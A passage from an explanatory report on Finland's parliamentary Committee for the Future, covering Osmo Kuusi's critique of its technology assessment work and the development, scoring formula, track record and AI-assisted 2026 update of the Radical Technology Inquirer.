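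Kuusi considered MPs' active participation a special strength of the Finnish system. A researcher at ITA in Austria told him that MPs there who got involved in TA could be ranked lower on their parties' candidate lists for the next election. The British office seemed to him to have managed the harder task of staying close to MPs without losing any independence.

Kuusi's interviewees disagreed with him on one point, the balance between threats and opportunities in their work. He thought that TAB and TA-Swiss focused mainly on the threats from technology and the Danish Board slightly more on threats than on opportunities, while Finland leaned towards opportunities. TAB and the Danish Board said they covered both, and TA-Swiss accepted only that it looked somewhat more at threats. Kuusi printed their answers under his own. His evidence included the introduction on TA-Swiss's website and a German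 report on genetic testing that warned, in italics, of growing misuse. A few passages like these cannot show who was right. Kuusi came from futures research, which looks for opportunities, so a balanced report may well have struck him as gloomy.

### The "time bomb"

The main weakness Kuusi found in Finland was that nobody was responsible for checking the scientific quality or political neutrality of an assessment. He called this a "time bomb" that could destroy the credibility of the whole activity at once, and thought this had nearly happened in autumn 2001 over the anonymous arguments in Energy 2010.

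The example supports him only in part. The MPs who complained objected to the anonymity, and a scientific referee would not have changed that. But a referee might well have caught the double claim in the thesis on nuclear waste. Lack of money does not fully explain the gap either. In 2000 POST spent only about 50% more than Finland, yet outside experts reviewed its papers. It kept costs down by mostly writing notes of a few pages, whereas the Finnish committee wanted long reports on broad subjects.

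Jyrki Kasvi, the MP in charge of technology assessment, took a different view of neutrality in his foreword to Kuusi's report. He wrote that MPs could not choose subjects and draw conclusions objectively, and called this a particular strength of the Finnish approach. He argued that politicians can see which political questions a technology raises and look at them from several sides. However, the results must show the different views, he added, because otherwise one party's opinion could be taken for the truth. He also warned against MPs using assessments for their pet projects, and wrote that there had been "clear indications in this direction" in recent years, but did not say which projects he meant.

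### Citizens and the consensus conference

Kasvi thought the most serious fault was the lack of public involvement. He wrote that citizens have to live with the effects of new technologies, yet Finland had failed to involve them in assessing those technologies, and the media did not debate the results. He wanted the committee to learn from Denmark.

In a Danish consensus conference, lay people question experts and write a joint report. The first, held in 1987, dealt with genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The organisers advertise in newspapers and choose 10 to 16 people of different ages, occupations and regions who have no special knowledge of the subject. A personal interest does not rule anyone out, and a 1993 panel on infertility treatment included two involuntarily childless people. The panel usually prepares over two weekends and settles on eight to ten main questions.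 It also says which experts it would like to hear, but a steering committee makes the final choice. The experts may correct only factual errors in the panel's report.

Kuusi wanted Finland to try the method, and in 2005 Parliament had plans for a conference on health care. But he had doubts about requiring consensus, arguing that people who have to agree tend to stress dangers and familiar practices over new opportunities. This is plausible, but he did not cite a conference where it had happened. He suggested that the EU's regulation of genetically modified plants had not been optimal and wondered whether the many conferences on the subject had contributed to this, but he did not try to find out.

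The committee later became more open. Koskimaa and Raunio describe a 2013 online consultation on a law on off-road traffic, public events, and regular contact with schools and youth organisations. But the committee still could not organise public debate on technology as the Rathenau Instituut does. Höyssä said that with such a small staff "we don't really get round to it".

### The unit Parliament did not create

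As a remedy, Kuusi proposed a separate unit for TA and foresight, with enough of its own experts to follow all the main fields of technology. It would serve ministries, companies and the public as well as Parliament. He considered POST's staff in 2000 (a director, three scientific advisers and a secretary) the absolute minimum for good work. Possible hosts included VTT's technology studies group, VATT, a systems analysis laboratory at the Helsinki University of Technology, and the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku. The proposed unit was similar to the institute the planners had wanted in 1995, but with foresight added to its work.

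Parliament did not set up the unit, and the committee's resources shrank. By 2011 Sitra's funding had ended. According to Tiihonen, the committee had 73,000 euros that year for research, printing and translation, plus 5,000 euros a month for one special expert. The annual total of 133,000 euros was about what Parliament alone had spent on TA a decade earlier, not adjusted for inflation. There was no longer any money to translate reports into English.

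Tiihonen compiled her memorandum with Kuusi and Olli Hietanen. She calls both men the committee's permanent experts, which confirms the title Kuusi gives himself for his last years there. The memorandum proposed a cheaper substitute for a unit, a pool of professor-level experts from the Turku centre and other universities. In its 2013 EPTA entry, the committee still described the pool as an intention. Part of the idea survives in the staffing, as Höyssä, who joined the committee in 2017, also worked about one day a week at the Turku centre. At the time of her interview, the committee had four staff for all its work.

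### Why the committee survived

A larger unit would have given Parliament more expertise, but Kuusi came to think that a committee for the future also needed the government to tolerate it. He said so in his 2022 statement, one of many that the Parliament of Finland collected in *Asiantuntijalausunnot* (expert statements) for a world meeting of parliamentary committees for the future in Helsinki that October.

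Kuusi cited South Korea as one trial that failed because the government feared a rival. In such cases, he said, a suspicious government has the committee's work narrowed until its members find it dull. Ambitious MPs then stay away because they expect neither publicity nor a clear role in preparing decisions. He thought the division of labour between the committee and the government worked in Finland, where rising politicians from different parties also formed networks on the committee that were useful when they later governed together.

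Relations between the committee and the government were less smooth than this suggests, at least early on. In 2000, Arter found that committee members were "singularly dissatisfied" with the government, and that the government was reluctant to let the committee choose the theme of its reports. The Finnish committee has also come close to the danger Kuusi describes. Tiihonen warned in 2011 that MPs were losing interest because they felt they could not achieve much there. A few years later, in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, Tynkkynen asked whether the committee was having any real effect on society and admitted that some MPs saw it as second tier.

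Koskimaa and Raunio offer some support for Kuusi's main point. One of their interviewees contrasted Finland with Sweden, where the government ran foresight and each new government tended to stop its predecessor's projects. In Finland, MPs had created the committee themselves and had reason to protect it. By the time of Koskimaa and Raunio's 2024 article, eight parliaments had a committee for the future, so fear of a rival does not always prevent parliaments from creating one.

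### The network in 2026

Finland remains part of EPTA, the European TA network. EPTA's *Organisational rules* require a full member to serve its parliament, do TA or related work, and have its own budget and secretariat. The rules allow permanent parliamentary committees as well as offices within parliament and independent institutes, so Finland's lack of a separate unit does not disqualify it.

EPTA had 23 members in November 2026, when it held its annual conference in Athens, on urban mobility. Its lists of recent work that month included items from the bodies Kuusi had visited in Germany, Austria and Britain. The German projects included one on the potential and risks of AI agents, and the British briefings covered quantum computers and digital security. The lists had nothing from Denmark, Switzerland or Finland, but they show only a handful of the newest items. The Finnish committee's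 contact person in the network is committee counsel Olli Hietanen, who was one of the committee's two permanent experts in 2011.

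## What is the Radical Technology Inquirer, and how has the committee used it since 2013?

The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) is a method for judging 100 emerging technologies by how much each could change 20 areas of social life over the next 20 years. The Committee for the Future has paid for its development since 2012. Most of the committee's earlier assessments covered a single subject, such as energy production or stem cells, while the RTI covers every field of technology. Its developers chose this scope because the technology that transforms an industry often comes from outside it. For example, the mobile phone industry gave the lithium battery a major boost before car makers adopted it.

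*Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. All four authors have ties to the method or the committee. Risto Linturi and Kuusi designed the main parts of the method, Maria Höyssä advised the committee, and Ville Vähämäki was an MP on it.

### Who developed it

The committee's section on radical technologies, which Vähämäki chaired from 2011 to 2015, defined the need for a new method. In 2012 the committee commissioned the work from Kuusi and Linturi, a futurist who had led several technology projects. The two gathered the first evidence themselves in late 2012 and early 2013. Toni Ahlqvist joined them in writing the first report, which came out in Finnish in 2013. Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo translated, updated and edited it for the 2014 English edition.

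Linturi did the larger share of the work after that. According to the 2022 paper's contribution statement, he, Kuusi and Vähämäki designed the principles. Linturi then collected and organised the material, turned the principles into a working procedure, and was the sole or lead author of the reports behind the paper, some of which Kuusi contributed to. Linturi wrote the 2016 follow-up alone. He and Kuusi scored the technologies together for the second full edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi 2018). The writer of its preface called it "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies".

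### How the 2018 edition works

The work began with members of a Facebook group posting and discussing links about technical advances. Each new thread had to start with a source on a breakthrough that might radically affect at least one of the 20 areas. Up to 2,600 people took part. The authors kept 1,600 links, often preferring popular science articles to the original papers because readers could find and understand them more easily. The links came from 213 people, nearly all Finns and only 26 of them women.

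The report sorts the links into 10 technology groups and then into 100 anticipated radical technologies (ARTs). An ART is a cluster of technical solutions that serve the same function or would remove the same bottleneck. One example is "Easy 3D printing of parts", since 3D printing worked in 2018 but was not easy enough to be common. Because an ART can contain several rival solutions, it was possible to anticipate progress on a problem without guessing which solution would win.

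They then gave each ART a maturity level from 1 to 7. At level 1, a research team has shown that the idea is possible in theory. Level 3 requires a laboratory prototype, and level 4 requires a working prototype that could go into production. At level 5, well-funded companies are competing to develop a production model. At level 7, competing products are reaching customers and demand is rising.

The 20 areas of life are called global value-producing networks (GVNs). Each is built around a need, such as passenger transport, health care or existential meaning. Linturi started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and business directories, adding a network whenever he found a type of organisation that fitted nowhere. Each network has a dominant regime, which is the established way of meeting the need, and a challenger regime, which is a new way that the ARTs could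 make possible. In education, for example, the dominant regime is schools and formal qualifications, and the challenger regime is independent learning, AI and practical demonstrations of skill.

Pairing 100 technologies with 20 networks gives 2,000 combinations. For each one that seemed relevant, the authors wrote a short statement of what the technology might do there. The statement for speech recognition in logistics was that a delivery robot could talk to customers and act as a shop. Linturi and Kuusi then scored every combination on this scale:

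| Points | Effect of the mature technology on the network | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect | None |
| 1 | Enough benefit to make it worth using | Not specified |
| 3 | Tangible | €2–20 or 1–10 hours per person a year |
| 5 | Significant | €20–200 or 10–100 hours per person a year |
| 10 | Makes the challenger regime possible, as one option | Over €200 per person a year, or weekly effects on one person in ten |
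| 20 | Irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | Same as for 10 points |

Members of the Facebook group and expert panels reviewed the scores. The panels met in 12 workshops with 88 participants, whom Finnish innovation organisations had invited independently. Linturi and Kuusi then settled the final scores and ranked the technologies by

anticipated value = maturity × sum of the 20 impact scores.

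### Self-driving vehicles as an example

The ART "autonomous cars and trucks" was at maturity level 5 in 2018. *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) reprints the 2018 text on passenger transport. The need is to move people comfortably, freely, safely and at a reasonable cost. In the dominant regime, people drive their own cars or take public transport. In the challenger regime, they call a driverless vehicle, which then goes on to the next passenger.

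Linturi and Kuusi estimated that this could save Finland as much as 10–20 billion euros a year. For a country of about 5.5 million people, that is roughly 1,800–3,600 euros each, far above the 200-euro threshold. A driverless service is also impossible without driverless vehicles, so the ART scored 20 points for passenger transport. It scored 20 for logistics and for safety and security as well, and 10 each for the built environment, exchange, automation of work and help for disabled people. It got nothing for health care or manufacturing. The 20 scores add up to 134, and 134 × 5 = 670, which put self-driving vehicles second in the ranking Linturi and colleagues give:

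| Technology | Maturity | Sum of impacts | Anticipated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 5 | 191 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 5 | 134 | 670 |
| Scanning of surroundings and positioning | 7 | 93 | 651 |
| AI doing local work from anywhere | 4 | 159 | 636 |
| Reading and writing whole genomes | 7 | 90 | 630 |
| Rapid development of solar power | 7 | 84 | 588 |
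| Platforms for the sharing economy | 6 | 97 | 582 |
| Speech recognition and interpreting | 6 | 93 | 558 |
| Real-time 3D modelling of surroundings | 6 | 90 | 540 |
| Hyperspectral cameras that identify materials | 5 | 103 | 515 |

AI dominates the list. Neural networks scored 20 points in four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures.

### What the formula favours

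A technology with small effects in many networks can outrank one that transforms a single network. Cloud computing got 57 impact points without scoring 20 in any network, while a way to cure and prevent dementia got 44, including 20 for health care. With maturity included, the scores were 399 and 132. The authors intended this, because they think companies in many industries will pay to develop a technology that is useful to all of them. The ranking is therefore a guide to how widely a technology may spread, and MPs can't rely on it to tell them which technology would do the most good.

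The formula also penalises early ideas. A technology at maturity level 1 that scored 20 in every network would reach only 400, well short of tenth place. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' aim of catching developments early. They write that they designed the scoring with the internet of 1993 in mind, and they think it would have earned between one and five points in most networks. But five points in all 20 networks makes 100, so even at maturity level 5 the early internet would have had a value of 500 and missed the 2018 top ten.

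The RTI adds up the scores for a technology's effects and multiplies the total by its maturity, so a strong score in logistics can make up for a zero in health care. Kuusi's earlier rule multiplied every factor, so a single zero made the whole result zero.

### How the forecasts have held up

The 2013 and 2018 editions differ in method as well as evidence. In 2018 the authors added the two regimes, studied the interests of the groups behind each, and completely redesigned the scoring. They also redefined some technologies. "Big data" was a single ART in 2013, but by 2018 the unrealised potential had moved from producing data to processing it, and they split it into several ARTs.

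Parliament commissioned the 2016 follow-up to check what had happened since the first edition. Despite "some clear misses", the 25 technologies with the highest values in 2013 had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25, and so on down the list. This is the best evidence that the ranking works, and it covers all 100 technologies. But Linturi had helped to make the forecasts he was checking, and three years is a short test for a method with a 20-year horizon. Faster technical progress also doesn't prove that the predicted social changes followed.

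The 2018 follow-up compared the total value of all the technologies in each network with its value in 2013. Passenger transport had grown most and technology for disabled people least, with education just above it. Linturi and colleagues blame entrenched power structures for the low growth in education and a lack of investment for that in technology for disabled people. They consider the two editions comparable at this level, but the scoring changed between them, which may account for some of the growth.

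By 2026 some individual forecasts can be checked too. Ranking neural networks first in 2018 looks very good now that they run the large language models used worldwide, although deep learning was already attracting heavy investment at the time. The passenger transport forecasts have done less well. The 2018 text cited plans to open the first passenger lines for the Hyperloop, a system of pods in vacuum tubes, in the early 2020s, but none has opened. It also cited a General Motors production line for self-driving cars and a driverless taxi service by Google in Phoenix. General Motors gave up its robotaxi business in 2024, while Google's sister company Waymo has expanded to other cities. The ART has therefore advanced even though one of its main developers dropped out, an outcome that bundling rival solutions allows for.

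Robotics developed more slowly at first. Björkroth and colleagues put robots at maturity level 3 in 2018 and humanoid robots at level 5 in 2025. They listed hands, power transmission and sensing among the remaining bottlenecks. Oxford Economics, in *Are humanoid robots creepy*, also finds hands hard to perfect and questions the business case for giving robots a human shape. In *Humanoid robots at work*, the consultancy Bain & Company considers it too soon for most companies to invest heavily, but expects humanoid robots to take on a meaningful share of physical jobs within three to five years.

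### Uses in Finland and the EU

The 2018 report listed new professions, skills shortages, and proposals for legislation, public funding and education in each network. Linturi compiled the observations on professions and what regulation should aim for. The report left politicians to decide whether to help a challenger regime or protect the existing one.

Linturi and colleagues say that ministries, teachers and company research departments read the report widely, and that the City of Helsinki used it in long-term planning. Experts cited it in parliamentary hearings, and the Committee for the Future cited it in many of its statements. The committee's citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because Höyssä and Vähämäki helped draft the statements.

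The committee also applied the method to narrower questions:

- In 2020 Finland's Board for Gene Technology was coordinating a survey for the European Commission on new genomic techniques. It asked whether the committee had looked at the field since 2018, and the committee had the relevant ARTs updated.
- A report on COVID-19 the same year examined how technologies had helped against the pandemic, and how the pandemic had in turn affected the 20 networks.
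- In 2021, *Towards a better future* described each challenger regime as if it had become well regulated and normal, and then checked it against the UN's sustainable development goals. Here the method started from goals that people wanted to reach, where the main editions had started from what technology might bring.

The European Commission started its own version, the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer (RIBRI), in summer 2017. It started from the 2013 edition but changed the methods to suit different aims. Its researchers collected their main material before the 2018 edition was available and published a final report on 100 innovations in June 2019. Kuusi later compared the two projects in Finnish from the standpoint of the future of work. The Commission evidently found the idea worth developing, but RIBRI's results cannot confirm the Finnish scores because it used different methods.

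### Weaknesses its developers admit

The 2022 paper lists four limitations. The most serious is that the scores depended heavily on Linturi and Kuusi. They considered having a panel for each network do the final scoring, but thought that five points might then mean different things in health care and logistics. No expert knows every sector, and panel members would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn them. Two people could at least apply the scale consistently, but any blind spot they shared could affect all 2,000 scores. The workshops were the main protection against this.

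Another limitation is that each technology has a single maturity level, although it may be ready for one use and not for another. Augmented-reality glasses, for instance, were close to maturity for maintenance work but much further from it for entertainment. The method also describes the start and end of the 20 years without the steps in between. The paper suggests that a model by Kuusi and Martin Meyer could help with this. The model describes how one discovery leads to further discoveries and new applications, and they had tested it with patent applications on carbon nanotubes and cellulosic ethanol. The fourth limitation is that the method is coarse. Its 20 needs are fixed, so it has no place for a need that hardly exists today, such as organising life on Mars.

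The authors were somewhat surprised that by 2018 they could describe a plausible challenger regime for all 20 networks, and they called for critical scrutiny of the method because it led them to anticipate so much change. Their concern is fair, because people who search the news for breakthroughs will find many, and few articles report a lack of change.

### From questioning an AI to using one

The committee took an early interest in AI. In 2021 it arranged a session resembling an expert hearing with GPT-3, then among the most advanced text-generating models. According to a background statement from the Parliament of Finland (2021), the model appeared as two AI personas with different descriptions. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* reports that members asked about poverty, unemployment, education and sustainable development.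 They wanted examples of how an AI handles difficult questions more than the best answers. The next year the committee published *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa*, a book on current and future AI by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022). Its 20 authors included Linturi but not Kuusi.

In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Linturi, Kuusi and their co-authors rejected using AI to do the RTI's own work, because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs and at imagining new ways to meet them. Two years later, Linturi and Höyssä were working on a pilot that used AI for almost exactly those tasks.

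By then the models had improved, and the amount of labour the method required had become a serious problem. The committee also wanted to pass Linturi's expertise on to a research institution, and a group at the University of Turku took up the work with him. According to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, the RTI also suited generative AI because its raw material is text and its results follow strict rules.

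### The humanoid-robot pilot

The pilot covered one technology, robots with two legs and human-like hands. Researchers gathered the facts about 11 manufacturers themselves, partly because they would have had to check anything an AI found. They then used AI to tidy up the descriptions of the 20 networks, identify the robots' possible effects on each, and score those effects.

To find the effects, the team gave OpenAI's GPT o1 descriptions of the robots and a network, and asked how the robots could promote the network's goals. They ran the prompt in two separate conversations. They then gave both sets of answers to another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it what was missing, especially risks. Claude also did the scoring. The results for manufacturing ranged from better product quality to mass unemployment and the production of illegal goods.

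Björkroth and colleagues concluded that AI had found a wider range of effects than the earlier expert workshops, in a fraction of the time. They also reported several problems:

- The first two rounds produced mostly benefits. Risks appeared in quantity only after the team asked for them.
- The models mixed up a network's goal with the qualities people value in it, such as safety and comfort in transport, until the team rewrote the instructions.
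- When scoring, the AI tended to add up points for different kinds of effect, although the method calls for one overall judgment.
- The models took instructions more literally than a person would, and without a good framework their answers were superficial.

The team left questionable results in the report so that readers could judge the AI's work. They suggested that GPT might be more reluctant than Claude to describe bad outcomes, but their test cannot show this because only Claude was asked to describe them.

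The claim about quality also needs some caution because the team judged its own results. No outside stakeholders reviewed them, although the 2018 edition had relied on such reviews to catch mistakes. A longer list of effects is also not necessarily a better one. The pilot found that humanoid robots would significantly change all 20 networks. That may be true, since the robots are so versatile, but there was no other technology to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether the AI would have given high scores to almost any technology.

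In his foreword, Vähämäki, by then chair of the committee's steering group on technology foresight, called the AI "a catalyst, not a substitute" and stressed that people had made the decisions. He proposed using AI to update the whole list of 100 technologies in 2026.

### The 2026 edition

The update, *Societal transformations 2026 – 2045*, by Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026), has the same five authors as the pilot, including Höyssä but not Kuusi. The minutes of the Parliament of Finland's Committee for the Future, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), list Höyssä as the committee's permanent expert, the title Kuusi once held. Like him, she both advises the committee and helps write its studies.

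The new edition keeps the 100 technologies and 20 networks but sorts the technologies into 12 groups. According to EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, the authors used generative AI in most steps, including the systematic search for new technologies. People did this search in the pilot, but AI could now do it in "deep research" mode.

The report has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which contain the scores, the scoring criteria, and a detailed entry for each technology with its sources and maturity level. The appendices are meant mainly for AI systems to read and are published as a data package with instructions. Linturi also built a public chatbot that uses ChatGPT to answer questions from the material. The chatbot could suit MPs, who rarely have time for long reports and could ask it about the bill they are considering.

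But the chatbot is another possible source of mistakes, and Björkroth and colleagues warn that answer quality varies between models even when the data and instructions are identical. An MP who doubts an answer can look up the score and its sources in the appendices.
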